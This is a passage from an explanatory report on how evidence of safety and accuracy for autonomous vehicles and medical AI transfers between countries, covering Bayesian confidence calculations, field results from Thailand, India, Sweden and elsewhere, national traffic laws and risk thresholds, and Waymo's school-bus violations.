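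| Possibility | X (home) | Y (host) | Weight at the start | After 1,000 home trials | After 10,000 home trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good in both places | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Inadequate in both | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Perfect at home, inadequate in the host | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Useless at home, good in the host | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

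Adding up the starting weights shows that they satisfy all three beliefs. Yet they give a confidence of 0.827 with no home trials and 0.847 with 1,000, so 0.899 cannot be the worst case. Confidence peaks at 0.858 near 2,200 home trials and then falls, and beyond about 5,600 it is lower than with no home trials. By this calculation, 1,000 home trials are equivalent to about 160 host trials, somewhat more than in the 2026 paper, but no amount of home evidence is equivalent to more than about 260.

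The third row causes this. Clean trials at home count against a system that is inadequate everywhere, but they fit a system that is perfect at home and inadequate abroad better than any other, so the weight on that possibility keeps growing. Zhao and colleagues called this the "too good to be true" case. The three stated beliefs allow it, although Salako and colleagues expected readers to object that nobody holds such a belief. An assessor who wants to exclude it has to justify doing so.

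*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) uses a stronger belief, called unconditional improvement. It holds that, with probability φ, the system is at least as safe in the new situation as in the old one, however safe it is in the old one. Confidence then never falls as home trials accumulate, but it approaches a ceiling, which is 0.915 when φ is 0.9 and there are 200 host trials. To reach 0.95, the host needs about 1,730 clean trials of its own if it has no home evidence, and about 830 if it has an unlimited amount. Under the most favourable of these assumptions, unlimited foreign evidence therefore roughly halves the local testing needed.

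With no host trials, a regulator's confidence that the system is safe in the host country cannot exceed φ, the confidence that the host country is no worse than the home country.

### What could justify "no worse than"

Engineers made arguments of this kind long before anyone wrote them as equations. Under IEC 61508, past service can count as evidence that a system is "proven in use", but only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this can reasonably be called too strict, since a small change rarely ruins a system. Other rules are looser. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one in safety, and the FDA clears many medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to devices already on sale.

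In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) expressed mathematically the belief that a new system is no worse than an old one. They studied a new safety system replacing an old one in the same plant, and their results show why this belief should not be used casually. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The new system's expected failure probability could still be about 1 in 10, because if it is worse, it might fail on every demand.

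Zhao and colleagues extended the idea to places, with a car that has driven in City A and is about to start in City B. They mention a move to another country as a change of the same kind. The assessor begins 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and on that basis 69 million miles without a death in City A are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as they are. How many more it needs in City B depends on φ:

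| Belief that City B is no worse | Further miles needed in City B without a death |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million for City A because the assessor has no direct belief about how safe the car is in City B, only the link to City A. An official probably couldn't say whether she was 80% or 99% sure that another country's roads were no harder than her own, yet the answer changes the required mileage by 150 million miles.

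The belief is easy to accept in the 2026 example, which compares winter and summer for one car in one city. Adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9%, as in the reweighting example above. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use this drop to motivate setting φ at 0.9, but they do not derive the value from it.

According to Salako and colleagues, such a belief follows from the reweighting sum when the failure probability within each type stays the same and the types that become rarer are the ones in which the system fails more often. A change from winter to summer comes close to meeting these conditions, but a move from Phoenix to London does not, because rain and cyclists become more common and left-hand traffic may change the failure probabilities themselves. Many pairs of countries will be mixed. Finland has more ice than the Netherlands but probably fewer bicycles per street, and no one can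 say which difference matters more without knowing how well the system handles each.

A maker can support this belief in several ways. It can test at home under conditions harsher than the host's, with extra trials of whatever the system finds difficult, so that the system should be no less safe in the host than in the tests. It can also run enough trials in the host to check that failure probabilities within each type have not changed. Finally, it can cite earlier moves, and Salako and colleagues recommend historical evidence about similar systems as the normal basis for φ. But the zero-failure bound applies to moves as well as miles, so a maker would need 29 moves without a bad one to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one move in ten makes a system less safe. Waymo's published record covers only five metropolitan areas, so for London a φ of 0.9 would have to come mostly from expert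 judgement, and the experts who know the system best work for the company that wants the permit. Salako and colleagues warn assessors not to pick whichever form of belief yields the best result, which they call "an unethical and dangerous practice".

All of this assumes that the software stays the same. For systems that rely on machine learning, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes using data from earlier versions to support a reliability claim as probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

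### Measuring how well the tests match the host

φ is a guess unless someone compares the tested conditions with the host's. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this comparison. The score, called the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each scenario type's frequency in the test suite and its frequency in the target operational domain. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have no scenario types in common. Because nobody knows the target's frequencies exactly, the paper estimates them with a range of priors and reports the distance as an interval.

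The paper's example has 32 types, one for each combination of five two-way factors: weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. It uses 1,600 artificial test scenarios, with extra weight on difficult conditions, and reports a distance of less than 0.005. This may not be evidence of a good match, because the example seems to estimate the target domain from the test suite's own counts, which would almost guarantee a small distance. The paper acknowledges the general danger that both sets of frequencies often come from the same limited data and share its biases.

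Even a distance based on better data could miss the differences that matter most. The distance between a home with 14% adverse scenarios and a host with 9% is 0.05. Adding the new type that makes up 1% of the host raises the distance to 0.051 but increases the worst-case failure bound tenfold. The score also covers only host conditions within the system's operational design domain. A regulator who receives such a score should also ask for the largest ratio of host frequency to home frequency across types. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound grows in proportion to that ratio, which is infinite for a type that never occurred in the home.

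The host can also let the operator collect the missing trials while the system is in use. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which an operator starts on a small scale and expands in stages. At each stage, a conservative calculation gives a lower limit on the chance of getting through the next period without a failure, and failure-free operation raises that limit for the following stage. This exposes fewer people to the early risk than a full launch would, but the evidence the maker lacked when it applied comes from exposing those people.

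## Medical AI in new populations, clinics and health systems

When a medical tool moves to another country, the patients, cameras, staff, internet connection and follow-up after a positive result all change. The tool can read images as accurately as it did in its original country and still work badly as a service, as Google's eye-screening program did for a time in Thailand.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

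Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness unless a doctor catches it early. Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take ten weeks to reply. Google's program could give a result in less than ten minutes.

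The evidence for the program looked good, and some of it was local. On stored photographs from 7,517 Thai patients, the program flagged 96.9% of those with the disease (sensitivity) and cleared 95.6% of those without it (specificity). It also had a CE mark, the European sign of conformity, which covered Thailand. A gap analysis limited to patients and their retinas would have found very few gaps.

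For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses over eight months in 11 clinics that used the program. Nurses often took the photographs in poor light while seeing dozens of patients an hour, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had designed it to reject poor pictures because a blur or a dark patch can hide disease. But a patient whose picture was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy.

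The program ran on remote servers, so the clinics had to upload every picture. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and the connection sometimes failed. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. Clinics saw between 30 and 200 patients on a screening day, according to *AI-enhanced rapid diagnostic testing platform for mass opisthorchiasis screening*. At ten patients every two hours, screening 200 would have taken 40 hours.

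The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected pictures alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a needless journey, but it also brought back some of the specialist work the program was supposed to save.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), the accuracy study that ran alongside this fieldwork, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the program had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists who checked the same images reached 84.8% and 95.5%, so the program missed fewer cases and raised about as many false alarms. The fieldwork and the accuracy study can both be right, because accuracy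 figures leave out waiting times. They often leave out rejected images too, in which case a maker can improve its figures by rejecting more.

Google has since licensed the program to local companies. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* describes these partners as responsible for obtaining local approval and gives a target of 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. Thailand's share is about a million (Google, 2025). Sanook (2026), a Thai news site, reported in November 2026 that the health ministry and the drug company Bayer were aiming to screen 4 million people's retinas with AI.

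Clinics in southern India have used Google's program on more than 600,000 patients. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Google staff, checked a random sample of 4,537 in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. The program rejected 20.9% of the images, against 13.1% for human graders, because Google had set a strict quality threshold to protect accuracy. It rejected 14.9% of images from patients aged 60 or under and 32.5% from those over 60, who made up a third of the sample. In a country where two thirds of patients were over 60, the same rates would mean rejecting about 27% of images. The accuracy figures from this sample are probably slightly too high, since the team left out images on which its three graders could not agree.

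A program that rejects fewer pictures isn't necessarily better. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested another program on images from a health centre in Moga, in northern India. The program accepted 99.5% of the images, including nearly all those that human graders considered unusable. It found only 9 of the 34 eyes with macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

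### Testing one program in several places

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from places that had no part in its development. Brant and colleagues collected earlier results for Google's program that allow a rough comparison across four countries. The figures are for moderate or worse retinopathy, although the American and French ones may also include macular oedema.

| Patients | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
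|---|---|---|---|
| United States, stored images | 4,997 | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| France, stored images | 874 | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Thailand, stored images | 7,517 | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| India, first group, prospective | 997 | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| India, second group, prospective | 2,052 | 92.1% | 95.2% |

The French and American results are within 1.5 points of each other. The two Indian groups used the same model of camera and the same version of the program, yet their sensitivity and specificity each differ by about three points. Changing the program's threshold had a bigger effect than either of these differences between groups. At a stricter threshold, sensitivity in the American group was 90.3% and specificity was 98.1%. The version also matters. A second version was better at detecting retinopathy in both Indian groups, but in the first group specificity for macular oedema fell from 90.7% to 85.0%.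 A host country therefore needs to know which threshold and version produced the maker's figures, and which ones its own clinics will get.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) is a larger study, with 115,973 cases from five screening services, though it compares services rather than countries. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, and its performance held up in all five services despite differences in patients and practice. It would also have recalled more women for further tests, 65 per 1,000 compared with 55. Health services might reasonably disagree about whether the additional cancers detected justify the additional recalls.

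Other programs have given less stable results. IDx-DR, an American program for diabetic retinopathy, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a large prospective trial. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024), which used Polish and Indian graders, its sensitivity was 95.9% and its specificity was 68.5%. At that lower specificity, the program would wrongly refer 315 of every 1,000 people without the disease, compared with 93 at the trial's specificity, and a country with few specialists may not be able to examine them all.

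Different grading criteria can account for some of a change like this. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review on diabetic retinopathy, describes a test of IDx-DR on Dutch patients. The program's sensitivity was 91% when specialists graded the disease by European criteria and 68% when they used international ones. The host should therefore have its own graders mark a sample by its own criteria before it decides whether a program has got worse.

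New Zealand has its own grading scale, which does not map directly onto the American and British standards behind most of these programs. Dobson, Jin and Whittaker (2026), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand*, describe a pilot there in seven practices serving Pacific communities, where lay health workers took the photographs. The team tested two commercial programs on existing local images. The tests raised doubts about how one of them handled differences in retinal pigmentation among the patients it was meant for, even though its developer had used New Zealand data to build it. The clinics' older computer systems could not share images, staff still graded on paper, and the health workers needed several weeks of on-site support before they could reliably take pictures good enough for the AI.

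### Ranking patients and getting their risks right

Of the Indian patients whom Google's program graded as having severe retinopathy, 50.7% actually had it. That proportion depends on how common severe retinopathy is, and 3.7% of the sample had it. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the proportion would be about 75% in a clinic where 10% of patients had severe retinopathy, and 21% in one where 1% did.

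The problem is easier to see in programs that report a probability, which can have good discrimination but poor calibration. A program has good discrimination if it tends to give patients with the disease higher scores than patients without it. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A program has good calibration if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20 in every 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. Halving every score from a well-calibrated program would leave the AUC unchanged, but the stated risks would be half what they should be. If a maker reports only an excellent AUC from abroad, the host country therefore can't tell whether a stated risk of 20% is accurate.

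Local recalibration corrects the probabilities without retraining the model. The usual method takes the program's probability p and replaces it with p′, where

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

Analysts choose a and b to fit the outcomes of local patients. Changing a moves all the risks up or down. Changing b spreads them apart or pulls them together, and pulling them together helps when a program predicts risks that are too extreme in a new place. With a at 0 and b at 0.7, a risk of 90% becomes 82% and a risk of 10% becomes 18%.

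Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease in the home country but only 3% in the host country, and that sick patients look alike in both countries, as do healthy ones. Then b is 1, and a is the logarithm of the host's odds of disease divided by the home's odds, ln(0.0309/0.1111), or about −1.28. A patient in the host country whom the program gives a 30% risk has an actual risk of about 11%. This is the same reweighting as in the previous section, with sick and healthy patients in place of types of scenario. If the disease looks different in the host country, the analysts can't calculate a and b from the disease rates alone and have to estimate both from local outcomes. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the disease, which at 3% means following more than 3,000 people.

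If b is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it cannot fix a program that ranks them badly. It can also hide errors when a program overstates the risk for one ethnic group and understates it for another, because the errors may cancel out in the overall fit while both groups keep getting wrong answers. But recalibration weakens premise 2 much less than retraining does, because it changes only two known numbers and the home evidence about ranking still applies to the program on sale.

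### A Swedish trial and a country with one reader

The Swedish trial of Transpara provides some of the strongest evidence for medical AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. The AI group had 53,043 women and the comparison group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, or about 82 and 93 women.

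The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading no worse if it could not plausibly raise the rate by more than 20%. It narrowly met that standard, as the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The gain in sensitivity was clearer. Hall (2026) reported in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with equal specificity.

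In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each scan, so neither group in the trial matches what an American clinic does now or what it would do with AI.

The trial didn't establish that one radiologist with AI does at least as well as two without it, so we can't infer from it that one with AI does better than one without. Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10, and according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans that scored 10 still went to two radiologists. One would expect most of the cancers to be in that group, and nobody in the trial tested a lone radiologist with AI on those scans.

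The trial does support importing the whole Swedish arrangement, including the second reader. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that in southern Denmark the first reader alone had a sensitivity of 63.7%, and the two readers together 73.9%, almost the same as the Swedish comparison group. If lone radiologists in the host country performed like Danish first readers, the Swedish arrangement might raise sensitivity from about 64% to about 80%. That is probably too hopeful for America, where radiologists recall roughly one woman in ten. In an interim analysis of the Swedish trial, the recall rates were 2.2% and 2.0%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). A radiologist who recalls more women will usually miss fewer cancers, which leaves less for the AI to add.

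In Sweden, where each scan is read twice, the 44% reduction brings the average to 1.12 readings per scan. A country that now reads each scan once would have to do 12% more reading at that rate.

Studies of AI assistance for radiologists reading alone have given mixed results. Breast radiologists in South Korea detected more cancers with the help of a different program, but AuntMinnie reports that Ambinder and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI in single reading. PRISM, the American trial of Transpara, should give a better answer. It involves 400,000 women, according to Topol, and tests the program in the setting where American clinics would use it.

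Several smaller differences would remain even if the number of readers were the same. Sweden invites most women every 18 months to two years, whereas American screening is usually annual, so cancers in the United States have less time to appear between rounds and the trial's main outcome would measure something slightly different. American clinics also use a different type of scan, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast, according to ScreenPoint Medical. The trial used version 1.7.0 of the software, which the company has since updated. According to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, the trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and nobody recorded the women's race or ethnicity, so the data cannot show whether the program works equally well for all groups.

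### Bridging studies and rules on foreign data

In 1998, the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings regulators and drug companies together, adopted guideline E5 on how drug regulators should handle foreign trials. The new country's regulator first checks that the foreign data meet its own requirements. It then considers how sensitive the drug is to intrinsic factors, such as the patient's genes, body weight and kidney function, and to extrinsic factors, such as diet, medical practice and the way doctors define a disease.

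If the host country still has doubts, it can ask for a bridging study, whose size depends on what those doubts are. When the only worry is that local patients break the drug down more slowly, measuring its level in their blood may be enough to set a new dose. When doctors in the host country diagnose or treat the disease differently, the company may need to run a controlled trial. A drug that is little affected by either kind of difference may need no bridging study.

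Medical AI depends far more than most drugs do on extrinsic factors, such as the lighting in the room where it is used. A sensible bridging study for an eye-screening program would have two parts. The first would run the program on stored local photographs that local specialists have graded. Estimating a sensitivity of around 95% to within five percentage points either way takes about 73 patients with the disease, or some 2,000 patients in all where 3.7% have it. The second part should be a short supervised run in ordinary clinics, because the Thai program had passed a larger test on stored photographs before the trouble in the clinics began. During this run, staff would count rejected pictures, time the uploads and check whether patients follow up on referrals.

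That last question can matter as much as accuracy. A trial in 24 Tanzanian hospitals, described in LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), enrolled 2,378 people. Among those who needed a specialist, 35.9% attended within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening, so most patients in both groups did not attend in that time.

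For premarket approval, the FDA requires, among other things, that foreign data apply to American patients and American medical practice, which correspond to E5's intrinsic and extrinsic factors. The Swedish figure for saved work would not meet the medical practice condition, even if the trial was sound. For clearance, the procedure Transpara went through, the FDA expects any foreign clinical studies in the application to have followed good clinical practice, including ethical review and informed consent.

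Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the data sets for a high-risk system to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it, as far as its intended purpose requires. Under Article 42, authorities presume that a system meets this duty if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. Such data would plausibly include dim photographs from busy clinics, but it would not reflect a slow internet connection. A provider could therefore benefit from the presumption and still face the connection problems seen in Thailand.

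These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied them from August 2027 to devices that need an outside assessment, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028. Even then, the provider will describe the device's intended purpose, including the setting. A CE mark allows a device to be sold in all 27 member states, but the Act does not specify how many of them the data must come from.

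## Different laws, customs and thresholds of acceptable risk

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo slowed to 5 mph for an American school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded back its stop arm, the sign that halts traffic while children get on or off. Drivers facing that sign must stop and wait. German law lets drivers pass a school bus stopped with its hazard lights flashing, as long as they go at walking pace and keep well clear of the passengers. The same manoeuvre, done slowly enough, can be an offence in Texas and lawful in Bavaria. Premise 4, that the host applies the same standard of safe and lawful behaviour, fails here even if everybody agrees about what the car did.

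### Four kinds of norm

Binding law is the easiest kind of norm to look up. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) considers a car that complies with British law and that its maker wants to sell in the United States. British drivers may not turn at a red light, whereas American drivers generally may turn right after stopping. Britain requires number plates at the front and rear, and some states require only the rear one. A car that waits at every red light and carries two plates is legal in both countries on these points, so the British maker doesn't have to change it. An American car that turns on red would break the law in London. Makers in both countries would have to change which side of the road their cars drive on, because Britain requires the left and the United States requires the right.

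Technical standards describe how to build or test a product, and manufacturers must follow them only where a law or contract adopts them. United Nations rules, which European countries apply, require rear indicators on cars to be amber, while American rules also allow red ones. An AI system trained only on European traffic might therefore mistake a flashing red indicator for a brake light.

Custom is what drivers expect of one another, regardless of the rules. A British driver who flashes the headlights often means "go ahead", although the Highway Code, the official guide to the road, says drivers should flash only to let others know they are there. On a German motorway, a driver who flashes from behind usually wants you to move over.

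Two countries with the same laws and customs could still disagree about the threshold of acceptable risk, which is how many crashes to accept from a car that follows every rule.

### Three thresholds compared

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for the vehicles to make roads safer. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, proposes the lowest level of safety the Act permits, which is matching such drivers. The department considers this a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents wanted a higher standard still, but nobody could define one, and the department feared it would delay the vehicles' benefits and depart from the UN rules.

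The department describes careful and competent driving through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and sets no crash rate. For automated lane keeping, RDW has been considering a different standard, that of a driver good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. Two authorities can therefore use the same phrase but hold a car to different standards.

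The UN rules require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk, meaning that any remaining risk must be tolerable. They separately require it to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, which overlaps by design with the British standard. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk by reference to society's moral ideas, which can differ between societies. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules said the rules rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass marks. That leaves a good deal to each authority's judgement.

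The third threshold comes from Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which covers new technology that does not fit the existing rules. The maker must show "at least an equivalent level of safety" to what those rules provide. This means comparing the technology with a compliant product, regardless of who drives it.

Some invented figures show how the tests can disagree. They give crashes per 100 million kilometres.

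| | All crashes with injuries | Crashes that injure a child on foot |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 50 | 2 |
| Average driver with an assistance system that meets existing rules | 40 | 2 |
| Careful and competent driver | 30 | 1 |
| System A | 35 | 1 |
| System B | 25 | 4 |

System A has 35 crashes in total, so it passes the European test, where the threshold is 40, but fails the British one, where it is 30. System B has fewer crashes in total than any human driver in the table, but it injures children four times as often as a careful driver does. An authority could well call that unreasonable, particularly if a software change would prevent it. The British draft also includes a principle against disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group of road users. But if System B were refused and average drivers covered the same distance instead, there would be 25 more injury crashes,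 although two fewer crashes would injure a child.

A host country with a different risk threshold can apply it to the existing crash data instead of requiring new data, provided that the maker breaks the figures down finely enough to show details such as System B's record with children.

There may still be too little data. If a system's measured rate were 35, a tester would need more than 300 million kilometres to say with 95% confidence that its true rate was above 30, even if the human rate were known exactly. Waymo has driven that far in America, but nobody has come close in Britain, and the department gives the shortage of data as one reason for not setting a numerical target. Waymo's American comparison would not be enough for Britain either, because the draft says that comparisons should use places like those where the car will drive, and British drivers who are sober, attentive and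 law-abiding. The department cites Waymo's earlier results only as a sign that the cars do better than an *average* driver.

### Traffic rules in formal logic

A computer can check millions of kilometres of driving against the law if somebody first writes the law in a form that it can evaluate. Researchers often use temporal logic, a notation for saying what must be true at every moment, or eventually, or until something else happens. *SanDRA* (2025) takes one of its examples from the German traffic code, which says that drivers must generally stay far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In simplified form, the rule is:

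G [(same lane ∧ other vehicle ahead ∧ ¬ just cut in) → gap ≥ d]

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". The safe distance is

d = vt + v²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

where v is the car's own speed, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, t is the reaction time, and b and c are the rates at which the two vehicles can brake. The first two terms are the distance the car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the other vehicle covers while it is stopping.

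Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h, and the following car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the one ahead at 10. With a reaction time of half a second, the minimum gap d is about 23.5 metres. With a reaction time of one second, which is closer to a human's, it is about 37 metres. German police can fine a driver at that speed for a gap of less than 25 metres. A fast-reacting automated car could therefore satisfy the formula at 24 metres and still be close enough for a fine, so the value of a proof of compliance depends on the numbers used in the formula.

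*SanDRA* uses formal rules to check manoeuvres that a language model proposes, because a model given the rules only in its instructions may interpret them ambiguously. Rules written in temporal logic can also measure how nearly a car complies, not just whether it does, which *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists among the advantages of temporal logic. For example, a car that is two metres too close has broken the rule by less than one that is twenty metres too close.

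Vague terms are harder to program. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes an attempt to put the Highway Code's junction rules into logic. The rules containing the word MUST correspond to offences, and some are fairly easy to write down, such as stopping behind the line at a stop sign. But the same rule also tells drivers to wait for a "safe gap", and others tell them to "take extra care". The programmer has to replace these words with a number of metres or seconds that Parliament never chose, and a programmer in another country might choose a different number.

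Exceptions cause a different problem. A British driver must not cross a solid white line, but may do so on a clear road to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. These two rules contradict each other in ordinary logic. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes the use of defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties and permissions in which one rule can override another. Even the German formula needs an exception for when a vehicle has just cut in, because the driver behind didn't create the short gap, and somebody has to decide how many seconds that exception lasts.

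When a self-driving car can't satisfy every rule at once, some planning methods relax the less important rules first. This works only if the rules are ranked correctly, and a ranking that suits one country may be wrong in another.

Formal logic also doesn't help much with rules that many people break. In Britain, government measurements regularly show that more than 40% of cars exceed a 30 mph limit in free-flowing traffic. The checker will correctly report every speeding car, but it can't determine how an automated car should drive in that traffic.

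### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of why its cars sometimes put keeping out of a school bus's way ahead of waiting for it. The cars had features to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved it on. Waymo identified the fault in October, updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November and then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 citations and no collisions.

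The school district in Austin, Texas, counted more cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Its letter to Waymo, which NHTSA published, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that can't explain the violation of 12 January 2026, by which time the district's total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Education Week (2026) reported that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025, although later news stories give six.

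The January case had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, says the empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote staff a query asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

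In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents came after the date on which Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But 14 of Austin's 24 cases came before Waymo's assurance, so the agency is presumably counting other incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026), but that period includes the summer holidays.

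Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million driverless miles by the time of the January violation. But most of those miles came from earlier versions of the software, and a robotaxi can drive a long way without meeting a school bus that has its stop arm out. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, also suspects that many violations went unseen in places where buses, unlike Austin's, carry no cameras. A host that receives a clean record on some rule should therefore ask how violations would have been detected. If the rule is peculiar to the host, the maker has to test the car's compliance directly. About 300 encounters without a violation would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the car breaks the rule less than once in 100 encounters.

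Austin asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. The company declined, saying that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. Koopman rejects that kind of averaging and argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in each specific situation. On his reading, System B in the table fails the British test as well.

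He also doubts the company's stated belief that, after the update, Waymo's cars were better than people around school buses. Austin had about 200 Waymos and 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, and he estimates the human figure at roughly 1 per 100. This comparison is rough, because a taxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car. If each Waymo met five times as many stopped buses as a private car, the gap would shrink from about twelvefold to a little over twofold. The number of encounters would settle the question, but neither side has published it.

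### Law or local custom

Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. Four of them passed while the Waymo was stopped, so a system that copied the surrounding traffic would have broken the law sooner than the Waymo did.

One argument for following the law rather than local custom is that custom can endanger people who had no say in it, such as children crossing the road. The law is also public, so a host country can test a system against it and hold somebody responsible for a breach. A company that programs a violation into its cars repeats it wherever the software runs, so it is hard to excuse as a momentary lapse. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States to remove a setting that let them roll slowly through stop signs when the junction seemed clear. Many American drivers do the same, but the safety regulator, NHTSA, did not accept that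 as a reason for a machine to do it.

Safety is also a reason to follow local driving customs. People expect other drivers to do what drivers usually do, so a car that brakes where nobody else brakes may get hit from behind. One respondent to the British consultation warned that overcautious automated cars could provoke more aggressive driving. The draft principles require both obedience to traffic law and behaviour that other road users understand, but these requirements can conflict on a road where nearly everyone speeds. The UN rules have a provision on unreasonable disruption to traffic, and experts were still revising the guidance on it in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

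Much of the conflict between law and custom disappears once we separate customs that fill gaps in the law from customs that break it. No statute specifies exactly who should reverse when two cars meet between rows of parked cars in London, so a self-driving car needs to learn what Londoners do, and habits learned in Phoenix could be wrong there. Where custom and law conflict, the law is the better default, because the car's maker benefits from faster trips and shouldn't decide which offences are harmless.

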